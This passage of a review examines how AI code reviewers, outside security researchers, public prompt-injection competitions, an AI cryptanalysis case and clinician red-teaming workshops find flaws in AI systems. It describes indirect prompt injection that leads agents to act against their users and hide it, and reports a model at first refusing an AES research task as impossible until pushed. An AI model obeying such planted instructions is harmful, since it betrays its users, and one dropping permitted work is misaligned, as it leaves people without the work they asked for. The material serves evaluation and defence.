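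Some of that harm follows from how good the drafts already were. If *a* is the share of drafts that work, *f* the share of failing drafts the reviewer fixes and *b* the share of working drafts it breaks, then

change in success rate = (1 − *a*) × *f* − *a* × *b*.

If a reviewer fixes a fraction *f* of failing drafts and breaks a fraction *b* of successful ones, review helps only when the drafts' initial success rate, *a*, is below *f* / (*f* + *b*). When Codex reviewed its own drafts, it fixed 64% of the failures and broke 7% of the successes, so review would help only if the initial success rate was below about 90%. Claude's drafts already succeeded 91.4% of the time, so Codex would have made them slightly worse even at those rates. It actually fixed only 30% of Claude's failures and broke 12% of the successes.

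Independence alone probably doesn't explain these results. Claude and Codex are equally independent of each other, yet one review helped and the other did harm. The more obvious difference is that Claude was the better programmer on these problems. Xiang and colleagues cite earlier work by Olausson and colleagues, who also found the largest gains when a stronger model repaired a weaker one's code. But with only two models, the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the reviewer's strength from that of the drafts' quality.

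How a reviewer changes the code also seems to matter. On one problem, Codex threw out Claude's working method for finding medians and wrote a new version that failed. In the examples that Xiang and colleagues read, Claude more often kept the draft's structure and repaired one part, but they did not count how often either model did this. One of Claude's fixes only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test program from reading the answer, and did not correct a bug in the logic.

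A reviewer that only comments can't break working code in this way. In *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect Result*, Kwon (2026) tested AI review that produces a list of findings and found that a second pass lost none of the planted defects the first had caught. It is unclear whether the second pass found more. One two-pass version found the defect in 22 of 24 runs, against 14 of 24 for a single pass, which looks significant (p = 0.017). But the 24 runs were three repetitions on each of eight cases, and repetitions on the same case tend to give the same result. When Kwon treated the eight cases as the sample, the p-value rose to 0.0625.

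### A different model or a better one

The contest problems measured whether the final program worked, while *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) counted the errors that reviewers found. Song reused the 30 pieces of work and 150 planted errors from his earlier experiment on fresh sessions, all produced by Claude Opus 4.6, and added reviews by GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

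A single review by GPT-5.4 scored about 32% on F1, a measure that combines the detection rate with the share of reports that are correct. A new Claude session scored 28.6%, which was not significantly different. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 24% and 27%, so replacing Claude with a weak model from another developer brought no benefit.

The averages combine two kinds of work with different results. On code, the new Claude session scored 40.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 37.2%. On technical documents, Claude scored 24.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 42.1%. Song did not test either difference for significance, and there were only ten pieces of each kind. The result for documents looks more reliable because all six setups with an outside model beat all four with Claude. On code, GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the planted errors (40.0% against 36.7%), but Claude scored higher because fewer of its reports were wrong.

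By Song's rough keyword count, 9% of the outside models' false alarms came from gaps in the models' knowledge. Most of these were claims that a real tool or feature did not exist.

Combining models gave the clearest gain. One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%). The difference is significant after correction (p = 0.006) in a test that treats the 30 pieces as the sample, which avoids the problem of repeated runs. But on the 29 pieces where two GPT-5.4 reviews could be compared with the mixed pair, they found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 may therefore have helped because it was a better reviewer than Claude, rather than because it was a different model.

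The 14-point gain is also less certain than its p-value suggests. Claude planted the errors and recorded their locations, and a program matched each reviewer's findings to that record. The program could credit a reviewer for naming the right line even if the reviewer described a different problem. It may also have missed some of Claude's correct findings because the language mismatch from the earlier experiment remained, with 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in English in the run behind the headline figures. Claude's results also varied widely, from 29 to 56 errors per run. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and Claude pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%. The mixed pair plausibly has an advantage, but its size is uncertain.

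### Checking code against intent

Zietsman (2026) argues that changing the reviewer doesn't make up for the lack of a written specification. Without one, a reviewer, even one from another company, can check whether the code is internally consistent but has no record of what it was meant to do.

One of Zietsman's own experiments provides a good test. Under international aviation rules, a jet must keep a final reserve of 30 minutes' fuel and a piston-engined aircraft 45 minutes'. Reduced to one line, the faulty function is:

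`reserve_minutes = 45 if engine == "jet" else 30`

The two reserve figures in the function are swapped. The line is valid Python and looks sensible, since a larger aircraft might seem to need a larger reserve. Anyone with the rule in front of them would spot the mistake within seconds. Zietsman showed the function, without the rule, to four AI reviewers five times each. Claude, Codex and Amazon Q missed the error every time, and Claude confidently stated the swapped figures as the official ones. Gemini caught it all five times.

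Gemini's success counts against the strongest version of the argument. It had no specification either, but it had apparently learned the rule in training and could compare the code with that. The same applies to common programming errors. In another of the experiments, Claude found five textbook bugs, including a wrong leap-year rule, in every run without a specification.

Knowledge of this kind has limits, however. American hospitals' coding rules forbid using a code for an injury's external cause as the principal diagnosis. All four reviewers missed a violation of that rule in all 20 attempts. Violations of a company's unpublished policy would be harder still to catch, because training on public text would not reveal the policy.

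Zietsman's preferred remedy is a specification written as automated tests, each specifying a situation and the required result. These tests caught every bug in the experiments, but that was guaranteed, because someone who knew the bugs had written a test for each. Real teams have to write their tests before they know what will go wrong. A more informative result came by accident in one experiment, where the comments in the code originally stated the correct conventions. Zietsman removed the comments after realising that the AI was just comparing the code with them. A sentence of plain English can evidently serve as a specification.

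Written requirements can be wrong too. *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements* (2026), an industrial experience report, warns that automated checks create false confidence unless someone first separates the enforceable requirements from the contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete ones. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, report that models judging code against prose requirements may also invent constraints and reject correct code. In Song's experiment, showing GPT-5.4 the original request barely changed its score, though a request to write a program is usually much less detailed than a specification.

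### False alarms and repeated readings

An AI reviewer can catch more flaws simply by raising more objections. McAleese and colleagues reported in 2024 that trained AI critics caught more bugs in AI-written code than unaided people did, but also reported some bugs that didn't exist.

In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) measured both detection and false alarms. In the main experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra audited short Python functions written by Claude Haiku 4.5, all of which had passed the tests Haiku was shown. Hidden tests then identified 110 faulty functions, which Dong used along with 150 correct ones. The faulty functions are a hard sample because the first tests had already removed the obvious mistakes. A second experiment used 81 faulty and 150 correct programs for steps from scientific research problems. Here the false alarm figure is the share of correct programs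 that the auditor flagged, not the share of its reports that were wrong.

| Code and number of readings | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General code, one reading | 10.7% | about 4.5% |
| General code, eight readings | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Scientific code, whole problem given as the task, eight readings | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| Scientific code, single step given as the task, one reading | 61.7% | 19.8% |
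| Scientific code, single step given as the task, eight readings | 72.8% | 36.0% |

(The figure of 4.5% follows from Dong's estimate that repeated readings gained 1.68 points of detection for every point of false alarms.)

If every reading had an independent 10.7% chance of catching each fault, eight readings would catch about 60% of them (1 − 0.893⁸). They caught half that, because later readings often flagged the same functions again. The eighth reading still added almost two percentage points, so the auditor had not reached its limit.

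Many of the false alarms on scientific code came from how Dong described the task. Dong gave the auditor a description of the whole research problem, and the auditor flagged programs as incomplete because they covered only one step. When Dong described only that step, false alarms on the same programs fell by almost half. The detection rate fell too, though the evidence for that drop is weaker.

Whether more readings are worthwhile depends on how common faults are. Suppose that 10 of 100 scientific programs are faulty. With the step as the task, one reading would flag about six of the faulty programs and 18 of the correct ones. Eight readings would flag about seven faulty programs and 32 correct ones. The seven extra readings would therefore find roughly one more faulty program and produce about 14 more false alarms to investigate.

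Instructions affected the AI auditor much as they affected the human security reviewers. When Dong added a sentence telling the auditor to look for what the visible tests did not cover, it flagged 25 of 56 faulty functions instead of 10. It may also have flagged more correct functions. A larger share of functions passed the hidden tests after one revision, but the increase was within the margin of error, so it is unclear whether the added sentence led to better code.

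Some flags counted as false alarms were correct. In a separate study of reported scientific results, the auditor flagged 12 of 74 supposedly clean items, and eight of those 12 contained real mistakes that the researchers had made when preparing them. Dong also cites an expert check of the scientific programming problems, which found contradictory instructions and tests that rejected correct answers. The false alarm rates in the table may therefore be somewhat too high.

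### When a specification, strength or independence matters most

Dong's results partly support Zietsman's argument. Three different AI auditors, with 20 readings between them, never flagged 57 of the 110 faulty functions. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of the 57, the written description did not settle what the hidden tests required. For example, if a task asks for the middle item of a list but doesn't explain what to do when the list has an even number of items, a reviewer has no grounds to object to either choice. The raters made this judgement after the fact, and one of them was the AI agent that had run the study. Unclear descriptions also didn't make detection impossible, since at least one auditor flagged each of 43 of the 68 functions that both raters judged to have unclear descriptions.

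A mechanical check against written records has the opposite weakness. In the study of scientific results, a program that traced every number to its source caught all 49 reports that disagreed with their records, but none of the 25 in which the same false number appeared in the report, the results file and the log. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, mostly by working out the answer itself. In this case, being able to do the calculation helped the reviewer more than another document would have.

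A specification therefore matters most when the correct behaviour depends on a choice or rule that the reviewer can't be expected to know. When the code and general knowledge are enough to reveal the mistake, the reviewer's ability matters more. If the only available reviewer is weaker than the writer, letting it comment on the code is safer than letting it rewrite the code.

The evidence for independence is the hardest to interpret, because a new reviewer usually also differs in ability and in how readily it objects. Dong replaced the OpenAI reviewer with a stronger model from Anthropic, which had also made the model that wrote the code, and the number of faulty functions flagged over eight readings fell from 33 to 4. This drop is weaker evidence for outside review than it appears, because the count included only objections serious enough to block the code. When Dong counted every remark,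 the Anthropic model flagged more of the faulty functions than the OpenAI model did (59% against 34.5%), but also more of the correct ones (34% against 19%). The two models also ran with different randomness settings, which gave the OpenAI model more chance of finding something new on each reading.

Paying for a different model to review the work, rather than opening a fresh session of the same one, makes most sense when the reviewer is at least as capable as the model that wrote it. It may also make more sense for documents than for code.

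## Security specialists inside and outside the company

Skill at attack is the ability to make a system do something its builders tried to prevent, which is different from knowing the product or the subject. The engineer who wrote the hospital chatbot's safety filter knows how it works, and a pharmacist knows which answers about overdoses are dangerous, but both may lack practice at getting past filters. A security specialist may have gotten past many similar filters without knowing anything about this one or about medicine.

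Companies employ security specialists, and many also run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of security flaws. A bounty also gives hackers permission to test the product, which they might otherwise lack. Netscape pioneered bug bounties in 1995, and web browsers still provide the best comparison of insiders with outsiders, because Google and Mozilla keep detailed records of who reported each flaw. The lessons from browsers apply to AI systems only by analogy.

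### Bug reports on Chromium and Firefox

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) covers 25,358 valid security reports from 2008 to 2022 on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. Outsiders filed 12,221 of them, or 48%. The paper also covers 6,066 reports on Firefox from 2012 to 2022. Outsiders filed 1,837 of those, or 30%.

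To tell the two groups apart in Chromium, the researchers started with the reporter's email address. But one apparent member of Google's security team used Gmail, and a former member kept reporting bugs for rewards under his Chromium address. Google staff also entered reports that outsiders had sent them privately, so the researchers searched the comments for thanks and credits. For Firefox, they relied mainly on bounty labels, then found about 650 reports that looked internal but came from outsiders. They estimate that they sorted 97% of the Firefox reports correctly.

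Chromium's internal reports include those from ClusterFuzz, Google's automated tool for fuzzing, or feeding a program large amounts of odd input to see what breaks. Any difference between insiders and outsiders may therefore be partly due to comparing a machine with people.

In Chromium, insiders most often reported memory buffer errors (32.5% of their reports), in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. Outsiders most often reported expired pointers, where a program uses memory it has already released. In Firefox, both groups most often reported memory buffer errors, but outsiders most often reported bugs in the code that handles the structure of web pages, and insiders in the compiler that speeds up JavaScript.

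These differences are statistically significant, but with thousands of reports even small differences would be. Some of the gap also comes from which releases each group examined. Stable releases, the versions that ordinary users run, accounted for 78.9% of outsiders' Chromium reports and only 50.1% of insiders'. In stable releases alone, Atefi and colleagues found that memory buffer errors were the most common type for both groups in both browsers, though the overall mix of weaknesses still differed significantly. Outsiders also filed more of the reports on critical bugs in these releases. Outsiders do seem to add something, but the contrast in Chromium is weaker than it looks.

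In 2019, insiders filed 1,908 Chromium reports and outsiders filed 1,241. Two years later, insiders filed 1,130 and outsiders filed 1,665, which raised the outsiders' share from 39% to 60%. Outsiders may have become better or more numerous, or Google's tools may have already caught most of the bugs they could catch. None of this shows which group is better at finding bugs, because nobody recorded how much effort either group put in.

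Each group also removes bugs that the other could have found. Once a Google engineer fixes a bug, a bounty hunter can't report it, even if she would have found it easily. Two equally able groups could therefore end up with quite different lists of bugs.

### How often someone else finds the same bug

Atefi and colleagues call it a rediscovery when a second person independently reports a bug that is already on file. They were mainly interested in what rediscovery suggests about attackers. If people keep finding the same bugs, an attacker probably would too, but fixing a bug that nobody else would ever have found gains little, and the patch may even alert attackers to it.

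A simple count of rediscoveries is misleading because a bug that Google fixes within a day gives nobody else much chance to find it. The researchers therefore also estimated the chance of rediscovery on each day *t* after the first report, using only the bugs that were still open:

P(rediscovered on day *t*) = open bugs reported again on day *t* / all bugs still open on day *t*.

If 1,000 bugs were still open on day 10 and other people reported three of them again that day, the chance of an open bug being reported again that day would be 0.3%. In the real data, this chance fell quickly over the first few days and then stayed at a low level for a long time. Atefi and colleagues infer that a limited number of bugs are easy to find, and several people find these at about the same time, while the rest can stay hidden for years.

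| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outsiders who reported bugs | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Bugs rediscovered at least once | 8.6% | 4.3% | 9.3% | 12.4% |
| Average days to a fix | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |

More than six times as many outsiders reported bugs in Chromium's stable releases as in its development versions, and those bugs stayed open nearly seven times as long. But the rediscovery rate was only twice as high. Atefi and colleagues conclude from this that bugs in stable releases are harder to find, presumably because developers and testers have already removed the easy ones. This is plausible, but the number of successful reporters is a poor measure of effort because it leaves out people who searched and found nothing.

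The table doesn't establish that about nine in ten bugs would have gone unnoticed without the person who reported them. Once a bug is fixed, others can no longer find it, and a hunter who suspects that someone else has already reported a bug has little reason to write it up, since programmes rarely pay for duplicates. The rates also pool insiders and outsiders, so they don't show how many bugs only outsiders found. Overlap between reviewers can help to estimate how many flaws remain, but only if the records show which reviewers found the same flaws.

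### Bugs that attackers used

The researchers could identify only 37 Chromium bugs and 18 Firefox bugs that attackers had exploited. All 37 in Chromium affected stable releases, compared with 78.9% of the bugs that outsiders reported. This is as expected, since attackers want to reach ordinary users. The exploited bugs were also more serious. In Firefox, 62.5% were critical, compared with 25.8% of those that outsiders reported. The Firefox component that attackers exploited most often was XPConnect, which links the browser's JavaScript to its C++ code. Outsiders rarely reported bugs in it.

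Atefi and colleagues suggest that bounties should steer hunters towards the kinds of bugs attackers use, but there is little evidence for this. The types of weakness in the exploited bugs did not differ significantly from those in all other bugs, although samples of 37 and 18 could easily be too small to show a real difference. The lists also contain only attacks that somebody noticed. And a bounty that works well would create a gap between the bugs hunters report and the bugs attackers exploit, because attackers can't easily exploit a bug that was fixed after a hunter reported it.

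### How testers and hackers work

Bug records don't show why two groups find different things. Votipka (2020) looked for reasons in 2017 interviews with 10 software testers and 15 hackers, reported in *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery*. The testers worked inside companies and mostly looked for ordinary faults. The hackers looked for security flaws, for example through bounties or as contractors.

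Votipka was surprised that both groups described much the same process. They learn what they can about a program, work out how it behaves and which parts an attacker could reach, try different inputs, and repeat this until something looks wrong. They also reported similar knowledge of underlying technology such as operating systems and networks. They differed most in their experience of finding vulnerabilities, especially in how varied it was.

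| | Testers (of 10) | Hackers (of 15) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned from hacking exercises | 4 | 13 |
| Read vulnerability reports on a range of programs | 1 | 15 |
| Considered indirect inputs, such as data from a linked account | 4 | 10 |
| Talked to developers to understand the program | 8 | 0 |

One hacker spent a summer on a complex program and found nothing. He then read bug reports on similar programs, went back, and found a vulnerability in about a month. A tester found a flaw in how her company's product handled LinkedIn logins, and after that she also checked Facebook and Twitter logins. Both learned what to look for from earlier flaws. But testers tend to work on one product for years, so they see fewer kinds of flaw than someone who moves from program to program.

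Access to the company's developers could help or hinder testers. They could attend design meetings and ask developers what they had intended, which sometimes exposed a false assumption that no outsider would have discovered. But one tester avoided learning too much about a program because he found it hard to ignore what he knew. Access helped most after testers found a flaw, because they could explain it to the developers in person. Hackers had to persuade strangers, often by building a working demonstration of the attack, and a few said this could take longer than anything else.

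Another part of the explanation may be that hackers look for bugs they expect insiders to have missed. Seven of the 15 preferred some manual work because they thought it gave them an edge, and one avoided fully automated tools because he assumed large companies already ran them. If many bounty hunters think this way, outsiders will find different bugs from ClusterFuzz even if they are no more skilled than Google's staff.

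The interviews provide explanations but don't test them, because Votipka relied on what people said about their own work and didn't give both groups the same program to search. Software testers also differ from a corporate security team like Google's, whose members may have experience as varied as any bounty hunter's. The hackers rated their own skill higher (3.5 out of 5 on average, against 2.5), but three testers and only two hackers said they had found more than 500 vulnerabilities. Votipka suggests that this count depends heavily on the kind of software, since flaws in web applications are generally simpler to find.

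### Public competitions to attack AI agents

AI companies also invite outsiders to attack their models, sometimes in competitions with prizes. In 2025, Zou and colleagues described an early, large competition in which participants attacked 22 AI agents 1.8 million times. More than 60,000 of the attacks succeeded.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports on a later competition on the same platform. The competition tested whether an outsider who controls something an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, can make it act against its user's wishes. In most scenarios, the agent also had to hide this from the user for the attack to count. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

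Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither of which is still a current model. Even at 0.5%, about 12,000 attempts broke Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios. On all the models, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

However, the 8,648 successes can include many versions of the same flaw, because Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates. One idea in fifty slightly different wordings counts as fifty successes. The participants also had an easier task than real attackers, because they could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same model, many failed.

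### Who succeeded

The 50 most active participants, about a tenth of the total, made roughly 88% of the attempts and had about the same share of the successes. They averaged about 4,800 attempts and 150 successes each, compared with about 80 attempts and two or three successes for the other 414.

Dziemian and colleagues attribute the pattern to a small number of skilled participants. But if the same people led in both attempts and successes, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else and tried far more often. They may still have been more skilled, for example if they chose harder models or scenarios, so the totals can't separate skill from persistence.

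Skill, or perhaps luck, shows more clearly in the attacks that worked widely. The researchers looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios, and found five. Four of these groups each came from a single person. The largest group contained 63 attacks, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. The search relied on similar wording, so it could have missed any other participants who had the same idea but phrased it differently.

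Whoever wrote those 63 attacks would have been valuable on any red team but hard to identify in advance. Ten people drawn at random from the 464 would have included that person about 2% of the time. A company would choose by reputation, which should improve the odds, but nobody has published by how much.

It is also unclear what beginners contributed. The competition was open to all experience levels, but Dziemian and colleagues don't break the results down by experience or compare paid with unpaid entrants. Everyone could win prize money, though most people probably won little or none. The 414 less active entrants produced about 1,000 successes between them, but that group could include experts who took part only briefly as well as novices. Nine different people produced the fifth group of widely successful attacks, so the useful ideas did not all come from individual top performers.

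### People compared with automated attackers

The March 2026 competition had no automated attacker to compare with the participants. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla et al., 2025) compares manual and automated attacks, using 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges involving language models. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, although only about 5% of users automated anything. On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand were about five times faster.

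The users chose whether to automate. Someone who can write a program to attack a model is probably a better attacker to begin with, so the 22-point gap may come as much from the users' skill as from their tools. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to assign people to one method or the other.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which ten professionals and several AI agents searched a university network of about 8,000 computers for security holes. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, found nine valid vulnerabilities and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. About 18% of its reports were wrong, and the AI agents generally raised more false alarms than the people. Existing agents did worse than most of the professionals, so the software around the model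 mattered a great deal.

The targets were ordinary computers, and ten professionals are too few to represent their profession. The models have also improved considerably since then, so the result is more likely to understate than overstate what AI attackers can do now.

### The HAWK signature scheme

A case from July 2026 suggests how much AI models have improved at finding security flaws. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a mathematical method for proving that a message or website is genuine. It was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in it in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

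The one researcher who worked with the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the regular grids of points on which HAWK's security depends. The researcher mostly managed the project, for example by giving advice on how to keep track of ideas. The model supplied the subject knowledge and the skill at attack. Copies of it worked in parallel and exchanged messages, and one copy dismissed the crucial idea as unworkable before another found a way to use it.

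The estimated number of operations needed to break the smallest version of HAWK, which its designers had offered as a practice target, fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. According to The Hacker News (2026), the estimates for the two versions meant for real use fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸². Both remain impractical to attack. But HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and restoring its security would have required doubling its parameters or a similar change. Its designers withdrew HAWK on 29 July after confirming the attack.

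The model's 60 hours can't be compared directly with the two years HAWK was open to review, because nobody knows how many hours experts spent on it. The model also began where the experts had stopped. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had already proved that anyone who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics could halve its security, measured in bits. They had not found such a symmetry, and they presented their work as support for the assumption on which HAWK's security then rested. The model found one, and in the technical paper on the attack, Straznickas and Weis use a method by Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, to find the symmetry and van Gent and Pulles's method to recover the key from it.

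In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Ducas said three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Looking back, van Gent thought only one modest step had been missing. A human reached similar results later the same week, though it is easier to find an attack once you know one exists. The newsletter qtonicquantum also describes a weaker attack that another researcher produced with GPT-5.6 by a different mathematical route, in a draft dated eleven days before Anthropic's announcement.

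The experts already had most of what they needed to find the attack. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a cryptographer's blog, describes it as a more thorough use of well-known tools and argues that too few people have ever studied such problems. If so, the model's advantage over a small field of busy specialists was largely that it read everything relevant and kept trying combinations. That doesn't show that it understood lattices better than they did.

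### AI models as outside specialists

The model had no part in designing HAWK, so it was an outsider doing a specialist's work. Its independence is less clear because Anthropic, which had no obvious stake in whether HAWK survived, did have a stake in showing that its model could break something. That stake matters little here because HAWK's designers confirmed the attack. It would matter more if an AI company used its own model to audit its own product and announced that it had found nothing.

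The detection rate is also unknown, because Anthropic published its strongest results and mentioned several weaker ones but did not give the number of schemes on which the model found nothing. A test set called CryptanalysisBench does have a known number of targets. According to The Hacker News, five models broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes in its easier tier.

The models may also need someone to keep them working on a problem. In a second project, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to improve attacks on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. At first the model didn't attempt the problem, on the grounds that progress was impossible. Over the next few days, the researcher sent it several messages insisting on new ideas and not letting it switch to an easier cipher. It then found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, although still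 far too slow to use. A less persistent researcher might have accepted the first answer and recorded that the model had found no weakness.

The model took about a week to find the AES result, and two researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves that the method was correct. Neither was a cryptographer, so specialists might have been quicker. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, because anyone could run the program against the small version and see whether it recovered a working key. Cryptography Engineering warns that models are better at producing results that merely look right than real ones, so ease of checking matters to anyone who uses an AI attacker.

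Votipka's hackers similarly faced sceptical developers, and many convinced them with a working demonstration. Companies that use AI models as outside attackers can reasonably require the models to provide one too, at least for flaws that a program can demonstrate. A demonstration won't help with flaws like the chatbot's wrong dose, because few testers would recognise the error even though anyone can reproduce it.

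## Domain experts and the errors only they recognise

A pharmacist who tests a hospital chatbot uses her subject knowledge twice, first to think of a question about an enzyme deficiency and then to recognise that the dose in the answer is wrong. A company can collect good questions from pharmacists once and have a program ask them again after every update, but if only a pharmacist can judge the answers, the company has to pay one each time.

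### Posing the case and recognising the error

At a workshop in 2024, clinicians and computer scientists looked for harmful answers from language models to realistic medical questions. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) contains the prompts and answers. In one prompt, participants told GPT-4o that it was an orthopaedic surgeon who replaces joints and asked for the surgical options for a 79-year-old woman, a smoker with diabetes. She had severe knee pain even at rest, pain shooting down the back of her leg, and redness and swelling in front of the kneecap.

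A tester without medical training who asked a chatbot about an old woman with a bad knee would probably have described ordinary arthritis, for which a knee replacement may be quite reasonable. In this prompt, however, pain shooting down the back of the leg suggests sciatica, which starts in the lower back, and swelling in front of the kneecap suggests bursitis, an inflamed cushion of fluid. The question is also worded as if she were already known to need an operation, as a hurried colleague might word it.

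GPT-4o discussed seven options, covered the risks from diabetes and smoking, and rated a total knee replacement as probably the most effective. It also advised checking the hip and spine as possible sources of the pain. A lay reader would probably find this answer careful. The workshop concluded that the patient likely had sciatica, another neurological problem or bursitis, none of which is a good reason to replace a knee. Balazadeh and colleagues think the model focused on joint replacement because the prompt had given it the role of a joint-replacement surgeon. When they repeated the prompt months later, all five models they tried made the same mistake.

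Some of the other cases needed expertise for only one of the two steps. Two models agreed that an accidental extra dose of levodopa, the main drug for Parkinson's disease, could suddenly make a patient's movements slower. A worried relative could have asked that question, but it took a clinician to know the answer was wrong. In another case, a tester uploaded the same X-ray of a curved spine twice, labelled as before and after surgery, and GPT-4o described a significant improvement, though anyone could see that the two pictures were identical.

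### Two medical workshops

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger event at Stanford. Eighty clinicians, students and engineers wrote prompts, and the researchers ran 376 of them on three late-2023 versions of ChatGPT and, later, on GPT-4o. They rated 303 of the 1,504 responses (20.1%) inappropriate, meaning that the responses were unsafe, inaccurate or biased, or mishandled private information. About half of these contained factual errors.

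Many of the errors took time to verify. When a user asked for advice, with three scientific references, on counselling a patient about pain, GPT-4 cited three real papers in the right journals. A reviewer who looked them up found that none supported the advice, and one was a trial of treatments for depression. Other errors needed no medical training to spot, such as GPT-3.5's estimate that a patient whose last period began on 1 September would give birth on 30 November.

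The participants wrote prompts that were meant to be difficult, so the 20.1% doesn't measure the error rate in ordinary use. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review of studies, reports that clinicians who checked AI answers generally found occasional inaccuracies but no major harmful errors. The final graders at Stanford were six medical students rather than experienced physicians, although they could consult a medical library and a third reviewer settled disagreements.

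Both workshops used mixed teams, so neither shows how much the experts contributed. At Stanford, every table had at least one clinician and one computer scientist. Chang and colleagues observed that clinicians supplied realistic and ethically difficult scenarios, while technical participants supplied ways of testing a model's limits, but did not count how many of the prompts that worked came from each group.

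One of their examples suggests why the combination may be useful. Some formulas for estimating kidney function include a correction for Black patients that medicine no longer recommends. The models usually warned against the correction when participants asked directly whether it was necessary, but were likely to use the outdated formula without a warning when participants asked for a calculation with it. Finding this flaw takes someone who knows that the formula is outdated and someone who suspects that a chatbot will do what it advises against.

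The 2024 workshop was smaller, with 46 participants, 18 of whom had a clinical background. They worked in 12 groups for about two hours and reported 32 prompts that had produced harmful answers. Balazadeh and colleagues did not systematically record the good answers, so a failure rate can't be calculated. When they repeated the prompts two to four months later, the original failure recurred on the same model in 27 of 37 attempts. The other ten reports may still have been correct, because models' answers vary between runs and companies update the models. Balazadeh and colleagues argue that developers without clinical training may not recognise such flaws. This is plausible, but the workshop didn't test it, because every group included a clinician.

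### Automated tests built on physicians' work

The models in both workshops are now obsolete, and newer studies have automated much of the testing. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, used AI agents to attack 15 models. The newest was from June 2025, so even these results don't describe the models people use today. In one test, the agents took exam questions that a model had answered correctly and altered them for up to five rounds, for example by adding an irrelevant story or an impossible body temperature. The agents turned a median of 94% of the correct answers into wrong ones. That figure counts a question as failed if any of the rounds succeeded, so it reflects the risk from persistent attackers more than the risk to a patient asking once.

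For these tests, physicians wrote or screened the 415 scenarios used to measure bias, chose the criteria for judging open-ended answers, and checked samples of the altered questions. They judged 86% to 97% of the sampled questions valid, depending on the kind of alteration.

The bias test shows one way to recognise errors without an expert. Each model answered a medical question twice, once as written and once with an added cue that should make no difference, such as a senior doctor's opinion. A program then checked whether the model had chosen a different treatment or diagnosis. Such cues changed the answer in 81% of cases. Noticing a change takes no medical knowledge, but deciding that a detail should make no difference often does. For example, a patient's sex or ethnicity is irrelevant to some diagnoses and important to others.

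Pan and colleagues also reused 131 prompts from the Stanford event. On average, the nine proprietary models made factual errors in 62.6% of their answers and the six open ones in 72.5%. These rates are high partly because the researchers kept only prompts that had reliably caused errors in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Even so, questions that a team with clinicians wrote in 2023 still exposed errors in models from 2025. This suggests that good prompts can stay useful for at least a couple of years, although these ones are public and developers could train on them.

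Replacing the experts who read the answers proved harder. Pan and colleagues compared the verdicts of three AI judges with those of human reviewers, most of them physicians:

| What the AI judge had to decide | Agreement with the human verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Does the answer meet this written criterion? | 95.9% of 197 |
| Does the answer reveal private information? | 93.0% of 200 |
| Does the answer contain a factual or medical error? | 81.9% of 260 |

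The first two judges had a narrow question, while the third needed medical knowledge and missed about one in six of the flawed answers. The three samples differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, and judges built on current models may well do better. But the pattern fits the idea that an expert's knowledge is easier to replace once someone has turned it into a specific criterion.

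### Criteria from experts, lay users and models

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared how experts in nutrition and mathematics teaching, lay users who had sought help in those fields, and five language models wrote criteria for judging AI answers. All of them wrote criteria for the same tasks, first from the prompt alone and again after seeing an answer.

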